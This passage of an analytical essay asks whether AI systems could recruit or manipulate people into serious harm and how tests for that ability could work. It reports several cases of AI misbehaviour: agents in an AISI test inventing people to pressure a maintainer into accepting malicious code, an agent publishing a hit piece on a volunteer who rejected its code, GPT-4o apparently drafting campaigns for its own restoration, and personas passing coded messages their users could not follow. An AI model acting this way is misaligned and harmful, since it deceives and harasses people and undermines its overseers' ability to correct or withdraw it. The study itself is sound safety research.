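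The earlier formula for new threats has no place for someone like Chail. It counts people whom a model makes able and people whom it makes willing, and he was already willing and already armed. A third term would cover people like him:

$$\text{new threats} = W u + A m + B\,\Delta$$

*B* is the number of people who are already both willing and able to carry out an attack, and Δ is the change a model makes to the chance that each of them does so. If there are 100 such people, a chatbot that raises the chance by one percentage point adds one expected attack, and one that lowers it by the same amount removes one. Chail's case doesn't show whether Δ is positive or negative on average, because the same chatbot seems to have pushed him both towards and away from an attack within three weeks.

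Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital. The attack failed, and even if it had succeeded, it would not have been a catastrophe as Clymer and colleagues define the term. But the case shows that a technically very weak companion chatbot from 2021 could matter to someone planning a killing.

### Users who worked for their chatbots

In April 2025 a wave of ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what these users did next. She calls the chatbots' characters "spiral personas" because they wrote so much about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness.

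A typical user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long statement written by the chatbot, then gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests. By the summer many users had stopped writing their own posts and only pasted in the chatbot's words, and one user joked that people had become "copy and paste bots". Sometimes they did this so that two chatbots could talk to each other.

Some went much further, setting up forums and websites, publishing manifestos and campaigning for AI rights. They shared prompts to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and saved descriptions of their own chatbot's persona so that it could continue on another company's model. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up from March 2026, Lopez estimates that about 30% of cases led to projects like these.

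People did a lot of work without pay, and none of it depended on the model being good at hacking or biology. The vast majority of the cases Lopez found started with GPT-4o. The strongest predictors she names are heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but the cases also included successful software developers and people who had once sneered at AI enthusiasts.

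Lopez thinks the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it, and that some cases were harmless. She judges that most of the personas did harm, mainly by feeding false beliefs. The follow-up also lists mania and compulsive use among the harms. Most cases did not involve psychosis. Many people recovered when the chatbot told a lie too blatant to believe, and one recovered after a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the story.

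These findings come from one person, Lopez, reading public posts. The 30% is a share of the cases she noticed, and people who start websites are easier to notice than people who don't. She also wrote the follow-up, so it isn't an independent check. She found few transcripts of the private conversations, so it is often unclear whether the chatbot or the user first suggested a project.

### Who wanted the spirals to spread

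Lopez considers whether the personas are something like friends in need, parasites, or the first clumsy steps of a hostile system. She thinks they are most likely parasites that benefit from their users without intending to, and that most are probably not malicious.

There is little evidence of anything more deliberate, and what there is is odd. In one exchange, two personas switched to coded messages that their users presumably could no longer follow. Lopez decoded them and found rules prohibiting lethal force and a plan to recruit people to spread more prompts, with daily posting targets. Other personas wrote plans for replacing present-day civilisation. She describes these plans as very silly so far.

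A commenter on the post, nostalgebraist, objected to the comparison with parasites. The commenter argued that if users believed they had met a sentient being in trouble, posting strange text to help it was natural and generous, though possibly mistaken. The commenter likened the post to describing Christianity as text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that many users did act from altruism, but also from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbots had encouraged.

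Both accounts could be right, and in either case the chatbot's main achievement was to change what people believed about it. Once they believed it was conscious and suffering, they worked out for themselves what they should do. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine the same thing happening to employees of an AI company.

Personas could also spread without anybody wanting them to. Suppose that each one leads, through the text its user posts, to an average of *R* new ones. After *n* rounds of this, a single persona has produced about

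$$R^n$$

in the latest round. With *R* at 1.2, that is about 38 after 20 rounds. With *R* at 0.8, it is about 0.01, so the persona has almost certainly died out. Chatbots might produce thousands of strange characters more or less at random, and the ones still around a few months later would be those whose users felt moved to share them. They would look as if they wanted to spread. The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a comment on Lopez's post, where he described selection acting through both the AI systems and the people.

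A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. Such predictions are useful because posts collected after the fact are consistent both with a model that aims to spread and with one that has no such aim but whose most shareable characters happen to survive.

### A model that users brought back

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Many users grieved as they would for a friend or a lover and campaigned to have it back. OpenAI restored it within a few days.

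This may be the most important item on the list, since withdrawing a model is one of the simplest ways for a company to correct a mistake. The retirement also seems to have helped. CivAI reported that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had since stopped posting about spirals, although some of those users might have lost interest anyway.

GPT-4o may have helped bring about its own return. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the messages asking for the model back were "clearly written by 4o", and that he was starting to find this unnerving. Lopez at first thought the model had found such a successful tactic by luck, but later became less sure.

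The messages are weak evidence that the model had a plan. People who used GPT-4o for everything would also use it to write a complaint, and it would have written one about almost any other product just as readily. Transcripts in which the model raised the subject first, or kept returning to it after the user had moved on, would be much better evidence. Without such transcripts, the simplest explanation is that users wanted the model back and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to listen to them.

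But a model can benefit from a rescue it didn't plan. If people become attached to a model that later turns out to be dangerous, they may resist its withdrawal in the same way, for reasons that seem good to them. Lopez also points out that future models will learn from their training data that this campaign worked.

### Agents that turned on the people in their way

Two cases from 2026 involve AI agents, which work through many steps without a person directing each one. In both cases there was clearly a goal, and a person stood in the way.

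In February an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The post did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having anyway. But it did persuade some strangers to side with an unknown program against Shambaugh, a volunteer. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post instead of to his own account. This is his impression of comments about himself, not a survey.

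The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. It withdrew the article and apologised.

The person running the agent came forward anonymously a few days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to free software by itself. He said that he had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not stand down. He said he told the agent to act more professionally after people complained. He left it running for six days after the post appeared.

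Shambaugh believes the operator, and some evidence supports his account. A further instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes a record of the agent's activity, which ran day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. This suggests that no human was typing every step, but the operator could still have sent one instruction at the right moment, and he has an obvious motive to deny it.

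Shambaugh says that it matters less than people think whether a human gave the order, because cheap and untraceable harassment is a danger either way. He is right if the question is whether AI systems are able to cause harm, but whether a human gave the order matters a great deal for judging whether they attack people unprompted. If the operator is telling the truth, he gave the agent its task and its belligerent personality, but the agent came up with the idea of attacking a particular man.

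The second case has better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

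In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. Agents also sent messages to other people, one of whom suspected a trick and opened the code only in a safe environment. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding.

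The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs, or about 21% of its 43. That rate is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

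The testers gave the agent the goal of solving the challenge, but nobody told it to deceive anyone. The agent decided that fooling a person was a way to reach that goal. AISI calls the evidence mixed on how far the agent understood that the person was real.

Mythos 5 got the least out of people even though it is technically far stronger than GPT-4o or the Replika of 2021, probably because of who it was talking to. The maintainer was dealing with strangers who wanted him to approve their code, and checking such requests is part of his job. Chail and the GPT-4o users were looking for company and had no routine for checking what the chatbot told them. The maintainer's refusal is therefore good evidence that ordinary review can stop even a very capable system, but it shows little about what Parley could get from someone who talks to it every evening.

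### Money, small favours and an engineer's support

AI systems have also received money and practical help. In a safety test in 2023, GPT-4 got an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. In 2025 the agents of the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models work together, raised money for charity. In both cases people had set the goal, and each person gave little, as in the donation experiment with Claude Opus 4.6.

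Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, did better in 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen gave it money and enthusiasts then built a cryptocurrency around it. Most of the effort came from people. Andreessen paid for something that amused or interested him, and buyers of the currency hoped to get rich, so the chatbot needed to be entertaining more than persuasive.

Blake Lemoine's case was closer to what worries safety researchers, because he was a Google engineer. In 2022 he became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, said so publicly, and lost his job. As far as anyone knows, LaMDA had no plan to recruit him. Kulveit counts both Truth Terminal and LaMDA among the likely ancestors of the spiral personas.

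### Whether any system recruited someone for its own ends

None of these cases shows an AI system recruiting a person into serious harm for the system's own purposes. In such a case, a person would do serious harm that the system had proposed or kept pushing for, and the purpose would come from neither the user nor the operator. Chail set out to do serious harm, but the purpose was his own. In the AISI test, the agent tried to draw a person into something harmful, but it was carrying out the testers' task, and the person refused. Some spiral personas may have had their own purposes, but they mostly got people to post on Reddit.

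*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes a user who came to believe that AI is sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that they therefore had to kill OpenAI employees. Another user in the study showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

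Believing that one has to kill someone is far from doing it, and a chatbot can strengthen that belief just by agreeing with it. But between them, these two users had most of what a recruiter would try to instill: a cause, an enemy and a reason to stop trusting friends. The chatbots needed no technical skill to help instill these.

Successful recruitment by an AI system would be harder to detect than a failed attempt, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for a conspicuous event such as a plane crash. It is stronger evidence against crude or frequent recruitment, because some of those attempts would surely have failed in public.

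The lack of a goal also limits how much harm these systems could do with their influence. A chatbot that goes along with its users spreads its influence across whatever they already care about, and few users want anything catastrophic. A system with a goal could concentrate the same influence on the few people who were useful to it. Testing whether that would work would require giving a chatbot as well loved as GPT-4o a goal and letting it ask its most devoted users for something they didn't already want to give. As far as anyone can tell, nobody had done that in the cases of loyalty described here.

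## What human persuaders have done without material means

Human persuaders, some with as little technical skill as Parley, have used people's devotion to get them to do terrible things. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has done this. The human record is the best evidence of what words can lead people to do, but it is easy to misread because only the persuaders who succeeded are famous, and the most harmful had advantages that a chatbot lacks.

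### How Aum Shinrikyo got its scientists

In 1984 Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who had failed his university entrance exams, opened a small yoga school in Tokyo. The school became the sect Aum Shinrikyo, and Matsumoto began calling himself Shoko Asahara. In 1995 his followers released the nerve agent sarin on the city's underground and killed 13 people. The fullest account, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on interviews with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row.

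Asahara had no scientific training, so a test of his chemistry knowledge would have suggested that he was harmless. He got the skills he lacked by attracting people who had them. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and done research at a steelmaker, Seiichi Endo was a graduate student working on viruses, Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. None of them seems to have joined to build weapons. Murai was bored with his job and liked what the sect published about yoga and psychic powers. Nakagawa and Tsuchiya wanted somebody to explain strange experiences they had had.

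The sect moved towards murder gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual. Asahara made it clear to his senior followers that he wanted to hide the death, then asked for their opinions, and none of them objected. A few months later the dead man's best friend wanted to leave, and Asahara had him killed in case he went to the police. In November 1989 six members murdered a lawyer who was helping the families of followers, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Bleek points out in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that each crime made the next one easier and made it harder to leave.

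Asahara used more than words. Nakagawa was depressed after the lawyer's murder, so Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where recorded sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that this had built up his trust in Asahara. When another of the killers was just as upset, Asahara hugged him. One member testified that Asahara always assigned each crime to several people, so that each watched the others.

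The sect may have got Tsuchiya to make sarin without persuading him to kill anyone. By his account, Murai told him in 1993 that enemies might attack the sect with chemical weapons, and asked him to make a little sarin so that members could learn to detect it. Tsuchiya said he was reluctant when Murai later ordered far more, but felt that his rank was too low to refuse. He had reason to play down his guilt, although Danzig and colleagues believe that many of their sources were honest. If he was telling the truth, the sect got its most useful scientist to start work by lying to him about what the work was for. A persuasive model could tell the same lie, which is much easier than turning a chemist into a willing murderer.

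### What money and years added

Aum began with almost nothing and gained both money and followers through persuasion. Members who joined full time gave the sect everything they owned, and some initiation rituals cost thousands of dollars. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts the sect's eventual assets at more than $1 billion.

Money was a poor substitute for skill. The sect spent an estimated $30 million on a sarin factory and had about 100 members working on it, but the factory never produced any sarin. The sarin used in the sect's attacks came from laboratory work, mostly Tsuchiya's. He became a full-time member in 1991, seven years after the yoga school opened and more than three years before the underground attack.

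The biological weapons programme had money, committed staff and several years, and it doesn't seem to have harmed a single person. Danzig and colleagues give two main reasons:

- **Missing practical skill.** Working with dangerous microbes takes hands-on experience that people can't get from books. Endo ran the programme, but he had trained on viruses and the sect was trying to use bacteria. Bleek thinks it probably never obtained a harmful strain.
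- **Secrecy and rank.** The leaders gave the work to whichever trusted believer seemed closest to qualified, and they couldn't ask outsiders why it kept failing. Endo owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and his fundraising, and he kept his job despite the failures. Tsuchiya was a much better scientist, but people who knew less chemistry could overrule him.

This supports the view that causing a catastrophe through people takes abilities that developers already test for. A persuader can use only the skills his converts have, and one who knows no science can't tell a good scientist from a bad one. Parley would have the same problem. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took Aum's failure as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people claim.

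Danzig and colleagues are less reassured. They note that the sect kept trying after each failure, and Nakagawa told them it would have managed mass production within a few more years. They also think the underground attack could have killed many more people if the sect hadn't destroyed its purer sarin for fear of a police raid. The attack killed 13 people, and one the year before killed eight, far short of a catastrophe with thousands of deaths.

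Asahara was also very bad at persuading the general public. When he and 24 followers stood for parliament in 1990, the sect spent about $7 million on the campaign, and he won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes (about 0.4%). A study of his influence on the average voter would have found almost no effect, although he had already got several followers to commit murder.

Jonestown shows how far obedience can go in an isolated group. In November 1978, more than 900 people died at this settlement in Guyana after the American preacher Jim Jones told his followers to take poison. Many of the adults seem to have obeyed him, but persuasion doesn't explain all the deaths, because about a third of the dead were children and armed guards surrounded the adults.

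### Persuasion by text and telephone

A chatbot can't lock anyone in a cell or post guards, so people who have done harm from a distance are a closer comparison. One was Michelle Carter, an American 17-year-old whose boyfriend, Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in 2014. They met in 2012 and mostly kept in touch by text and telephone, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Roy had attempted suicide several times before, and each time had stopped or sought help. Carter at first urged him to get treatment but later encouraged him to kill himself. When he broke off his last attempt, she told him to continue.

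A judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over the suicide of Conrad Roy, although she was nowhere near him when he died. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court unanimously upheld the conviction (WBUR, *High Court Upholds Texting Suicide Manslaughter Conviction*, 2019). *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) quotes the court's earlier ruling, which referred to the "coercive quality" of what she said. Much of the evidence about their final call came from a text that Carter sent to a friend two months later, so her exact words are uncertain.

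Roy's case resembles that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot reassured him about his plan to kill the Queen. Both men already had the intention, and a partner they loved but rarely or never met in person affected whether they acted on it. Roy had turned back several times before, so Carter's influence may well have been decisive. But Roy was very vulnerable and harmed only himself, and most people would resist much more strongly if asked to kill others.

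The Islamic State's online recruiters asked people to kill others. In *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017) studied members of the group who used social media and encrypted messages to encourage and guide sympathisers in the West. These "virtual entrepreneurs" had contact with the plotters in at least eight of the 38 plots and attacks that the group inspired in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. They also played a part in at least six other cases, such as attempts to travel to Syria. The 14 cases involved 19 people in the United States.

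Very few of the plots worked. Of the eight American ones, only the attack on an exhibition in Garland, Texas, seems to have reached its target, and the only people who died were the two attackers. One recruiter put a sympathiser in touch with a supposed accomplice who was an FBI informant. Another would-be attacker had three accomplices, all working for the FBI. At least one man refused when the recruiters asked him to carry out an attack, although he had been debating with members of the group online.

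A single recruiter, Rachid Kassim, had links to at least two plots that attackers carried out in France. Investigators think he was also behind more than half of the 17 plots that authorities foiled there in 2016. If they are right and he had no other successes, he had two successes and at least nine failures, a success rate of at most about 18%.

These figures measure how often the plots succeeded, not how often persuasion did. Most of the plotters were willing to attack, but the police stopped them. Nearly all of them already sympathised with the Islamic State before a recruiter got involved, so the cases provide little evidence about whether messages could turn an ordinary person into a killer. A recruiter might offer approval, company and a sense of urgency, and Parley could offer all three without knowing anything about weapons.

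### What romance fraud gets from ordinary people

Romance fraudsters pretend to fall in love with people online, keep up the relationship for weeks or months, and then ask for money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 17,910 complaints of romance and similar confidence fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $672 million. The average was about $37,500 per complaint, but a few very large losses raise that figure. In reports to the Federal Trade Commission, the median loss for 2023 was $2,000. The true total is probably higher, because many victims are too ashamed to come forward.

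Even the median loss is far more than the £1 limit in the donation experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the difference must come from the weeks that fraudsters spend building a false relationship. Fraudsters also make many failed approaches that nobody counts, so the losses don't show how likely a given person is to pay.

Some victims also receive stolen money and pass it on for a partner they have never met, often without realising that they are helping a criminal. Like Tsuchiya, if his account is true, they do harmful work that has been falsely described to them. Developers therefore can't rely on conscience to stop people from doing harm for a persuasive model, because someone who thinks they are helping a loved one has no reason to feel guilty. Protection depends on the victim, or somebody around them, discovering what the request is really for.

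### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of words on mass violence concerns RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. David Yanagizawa-Drott studied its effect in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so he could compare how many people from each village the courts later prosecuted for taking part. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence. The broadcasts increased militia violence more through its spread to neighbouring villages than through people who could hear the station themselves.

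Other researchers doubt that radio mattered so much. The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007, partly from interviews with convicted perpetrators, that most of them joined in because of face-to-face pressure from local leaders and neighbours. Gordon Danning objected in 2018 that a map of where people could receive a signal doesn't show who was listening. Many villagers had no radio, and those who did could listen to other stations.

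The two accounts are partly compatible. If radio accounted for a tenth of the perpetrators, other causes accounted for the rest, and the violence presumably spread between villages through people who knew each other. Even a tenth would be a catastrophe, since at least half a million people died. But the station's backers were allies of the people organising the genocide, and soldiers and militias were already killing. The estimate therefore shows what propaganda might add to violence that others have organised. Copies of a chatbot all promoting the same message could do comparable harm only in a society in a similar state.

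### Counting the failures

People remember all of these cases, which makes persuasion look more powerful than it usually is. Thousands of religious leaders have had devoted followers and never hurt anyone. After the Aum attack, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or similar weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism (2019)*. No such attack came in that time. Aum's vivid success had made similar attacks seem much more likely than they were.

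To get a success rate, researchers would need to know how many people had tried. If *n* independent attempts have all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% level of confidence. The earlier example with 10,000 able people required a chance of no more than about one in a million for each of them. Human history could show that for human persuaders only if it contained about three million comparable attempts, all of them failures. Nobody has a list like that, and Aum did get several scientists to help with its attacks.

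The rarity of such disasters is weak evidence that persuasion alone can't cause them. Very few persuasive people have wanted to cause mass death, so disasters may be rare because few people tried rather than because those who tried failed. This matters because an argument that an AI system is unable to cause such harm has to assume that it tries. The record probably also omits some successes, since a person who quietly talks someone else into a crime may never be caught.

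### What carries over to AI systems

| Case | Contact | What the persuader had besides words |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Mostly in person | Communal living, money, force and about ten years |
| Jonestown | In person | An isolated settlement and armed guards |
| Rwandan radio | Broadcast | Powerful allies, with killing already under way |
| Michelle Carter | Mostly text and telephone | A relationship of about two years |
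| Virtual entrepreneurs | Online messages | A famous cause and an organisation behind them |
| Romance fraud | Text and voice | False identities and, often, a criminal organisation |

The persuaders behind mass deaths all had something that an AI system lacks by itself, such as a place where followers lived together or armed people who would enforce orders. Those who worked mainly through messages caused a single death, a few attacks or financial losses. This offers developers some reassurance, but six cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a rule. An AI system's followers could also supply what it lacks, as Asahara's did when they bought land and guarded the doors for him.

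AI systems have advantages that none of these people had. The Islamic State's main group of English-speaking recruiters had about a dozen members, and each could keep up a limited number of conversations. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, privately and without tiring, so it doesn't have to choose whom to spend time on.

A developer can also switch a model off or retrain it, which is much easier than stopping a human recruiter. American and allied strikes killed three of the dozen or so recruiters in 2015 and 2016. Six of the eight American plots date from 2015 and few came later, so removing the recruiters may have helped, but the Islamic State was also losing territory at the time. However, switching off a model is a form of control, so it can't support an inability argument, and it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

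The human record supports a rough lower bound on the harm an AI could do through persuasion. People with ordinary human abilities have used messages alone to help sympathisers decide to attack, and to get people with no harmful aim to hand over their savings. A model that matched a skilled human persuader and tried to do the same would sometimes succeed. The record is much weaker evidence that persuasion could cause a catastrophe, because even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientists and used force, did not cause one.

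The record of human persuaders doesn't support an upper bound on the risk from a model that is more persuasive than people, or from one that talks to far more of them. It might support a bound for a model that is clearly less persuasive than an ordinary friend, but that bound would apply to each relationship and not to the whole service. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one close friendship in 100 million leads somebody to attempt mass murder. A chatbot no more influential than a friend, with 10 million users who feel close to it, would then lead to 0.1 expected attempts. Most attempts would probably fail, as Aum's usually did. But a developer who relied on such a bound would need evidence that lonely or resentful people are no more common among the chatbot's devoted users than among people with close friends.

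## What a test would have to show

Evidence could support a narrow claim, such as that a model sorting emails for a few hundred trained staff can't influence people. The broad claim that Parley couldn't talk anyone into causing a catastrophe is much harder to support. To test it directly, researchers would have to try to get millions of people with dangerous jobs to do terrible things.

### Direct and indirect arguments

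Dassanayake and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a model is unable to manipulate people. The direct way is to show that it fails when it tries to manipulate real people in realistic tests. The indirect way is to show through tests that it lacks another ability that manipulation requires.

For the direct kind, they sketch a test inside an AI company. An employee does an ordinary job, such as debugging code, with help from an AI assistant. The assistant has a hidden side task, which it can complete only if the employee does one particular thing, such as revealing a password or running a command that needs special privileges. The act should look at least a little suspicious, because otherwise the assistant could simply ask, but it can't be so extreme that nobody would do it.

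That last rule makes the test workable, but it means that even a perfect version would show only whether a model can get people to break rules at work. The developer would have to infer whether the model could also persuade someone to do something nearly everyone finds unthinkable, such as releasing a pathogen.

For indirect arguments, Dassanayake and colleagues list three abilities: strategic planning, theory of mind and situational awareness, which includes knowing where the model is running and which people around it have which powers. They rank these arguments lower because a model might manage without the abilities. An experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that their caution is justified. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding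 others. In the harder version, the persuader first had to find out what the target knew and valued.

When people played the target, OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%, a gap that could be chance. The model asked those people almost nothing about what they knew or wanted, and gave them a lot of facts. When the target was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than chance, and human persuaders 29%. A developer who saw only the results with the program could have taken them as proof that o3 lacked the theory of mind that manipulation needs.

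The model o3 failed a carefully designed test of a supposedly necessary skill and still persuaded people at least about as well as humans did. A long deception might still require that skill, and choosing between policy proposals in a game has no real consequences for anyone. But many exceptions like this would undermine an indirect argument that a model can't persuade people because it lacks a particular skill.

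### Whether leading models still lack these abilities

In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues judged that leading models had only basic self-knowledge, struggled with long-term planning and often failed to follow complicated beliefs about other beliefs. That judgement no longer holds for the best models, though the evidence is stronger for some abilities than for others.

One part of situational awareness is telling a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did best. These scores are little evidence of whether a model knows who in a company can approve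 what, which would matter more for manipulation.

The evidence on planning is mixed. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on running a simulated start-up for a year, with employees to manage and some clients who acted in bad faith. Only three consistently ended with more than the $200,000 they started with. But the best, Claude Opus 4.6, ended with $1.27 million on average, so at least one model could keep a plan going through hundreds of steps.

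Models' theory of mind has improved too. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more with the setting than theirs did. All the models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

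A developer of a leading model therefore can't rely on the 2025 judgement. Parley's developer might still show that Parley plans badly, since most models in the start-up simulation did. The developer would then have to explain why Parley, unlike o3, couldn't persuade people without planning.

### Anthropic's test of human decisions

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early test of the direct kind, called "human decision sabotage". People made fictional business decisions that depended on more documents than they could read without an AI model's help. Researchers told the model to steer them towards the wrong decision without arousing suspicion. Some versions of the model pushed harder than others, and a control version didn't try to influence anyone. The researchers recorded how often people decided correctly and how suspicious they became.

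People who worked with the most aggressive version of the model made the correct decision less often but became more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the attempt or found it when they checked the model's work, while others accepted its advice without question. Anthropic warned that the people who did so might have been apathetic or too trusting, so the model was not necessarily skilled at manipulation.

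The reason an employee approves a dangerous change hardly matters for an inability argument. If they approve it because it is late on a Friday, the change still goes through. The argument does depend on whether real employees would be as careless as people deciding about an imaginary business, which this test can't show.

The design improves on opinion studies by measuring a decision, and by measuring suspicion alongside success. Suspicion matters because a model that succeeds once but gets caught may not get a second chance. Anthropic called the experiment small and artificial, and Anthropic's models have improved a lot since, so the result is not evidence about current ones.

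### How many people a test would need

Dassanayake and colleagues give an example of what a developer might have to show: 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Suppose that the model tries once with each of *n* people and always fails. If its true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of that many failures in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*, so the developer needs

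$$0.999^n \le 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}603$$

A test of one task would need about 4,600 people, all independent of one another. If one of them gives in, the number needed rises to about 6,600. Testing one task for each of the six forms of manipulation in the scheme would take about 27,600 people.

Researchers can recruit that many people for short conversations, since the persuasion experiments reported in *Science* had almost 77,000 participants. Recruiting that many for a relationship that lasts weeks would be much harder. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots had about 2,000 people, fewer than half the number needed for a single task.

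A fairly safe model would also often fail the test. If its true success rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have a 90% chance of succeeding with at least one of 4,603 people. The developer would then need a bigger sample to show that the rate was below the limit.

Passing would be less reassuring than it seems, because even a low success rate adds up over many attempts. A model with a true success rate just under 0.1% could still succeed almost a million times if it tried once with each of a billion users. If it tried to manipulate the same person every working day, with an independent 0.1% chance of success each time, it would have about a 22% chance of succeeding within a year. Dassanayake and colleagues, however, had in mind the staff of one company and offered the 0.1% figure only as an example.

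A model could also persuade half of all susceptible people and stay well within the limit. If one person in 1,000 is susceptible and the model persuades nobody else, its overall rate is 0.05%.

Stricter limits quickly become impossible to test, because testing a small success rate *p* takes about 4.6/*p* people. In the earlier example, 10,000 people were able to cause a catastrophe, and the chance of winning over each of them had to be no more than about one in a million. Testing that directly would take 4.6 million such people, 460 times as many as the example has.

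Researchers can get around this problem for the model's half of a conversation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ran each request through a model many times to find how likely it was to produce a harmful answer. They then used the riskiest requests in a small sample to predict the highest risk in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The same method could estimate how rarely Parley would send a message urging someone to violence, but not how rarely a person would obey, because nobody can wipe a person's memory and run the conversation again.

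### Why hacking is easier to test

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument about hacking. They start with the easiest ways a model could help an attacker, choose tasks that stand in for those attacks, and compare the model's scores with those of people at different skill levels. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters.

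| | Hacking | Influence over people |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Testers can build a close copy of a real system | Nobody can build a copy of a biologist |
| The harmful act | The attack can succeed completely on the copy | Only a harmless substitute is allowed |
| Repetition | Testers reset the system and run the test again | Each attempt changes the person, so the next one needs somebody new |
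| Scoring | A program checks for the hidden string | Researchers have to see what the person does, perhaps weeks later |
| The hardest case | Testers can plant a flaw that they know is exploitable | Nobody knows the most persuasive thing anyone could say |

The last difference makes elicitation harder. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving a model's instructions, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. Each round of improvement takes computing time in a hacking test and another group of participants in an influence test. The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive in the *Science* experiments needed data from more than 56,000 conversations. Testers also can't tell whether they stopped near a model's best performance or far below it, because there is no known upper limit on how persuadable people are.

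Another problem is that the participants are unlikely to be the people testers are most worried about. Paid volunteers are rarely weapons officers, and a responsible ethics committee would hesitate to let a model try to manipulate someone in the middle of a breakdown. Tests of hacking have less of this problem, because testers can usually reproduce the kind of computer system that worries them most.

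Hacking tests have weaknesses too. Goemans and colleagues say that volunteers in studies of human attackers may be less motivated than real attackers. They also set no numerical limit on risk, because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to one. If they were right about hacking, a figure like 0.1% for manipulation deserves even less trust.

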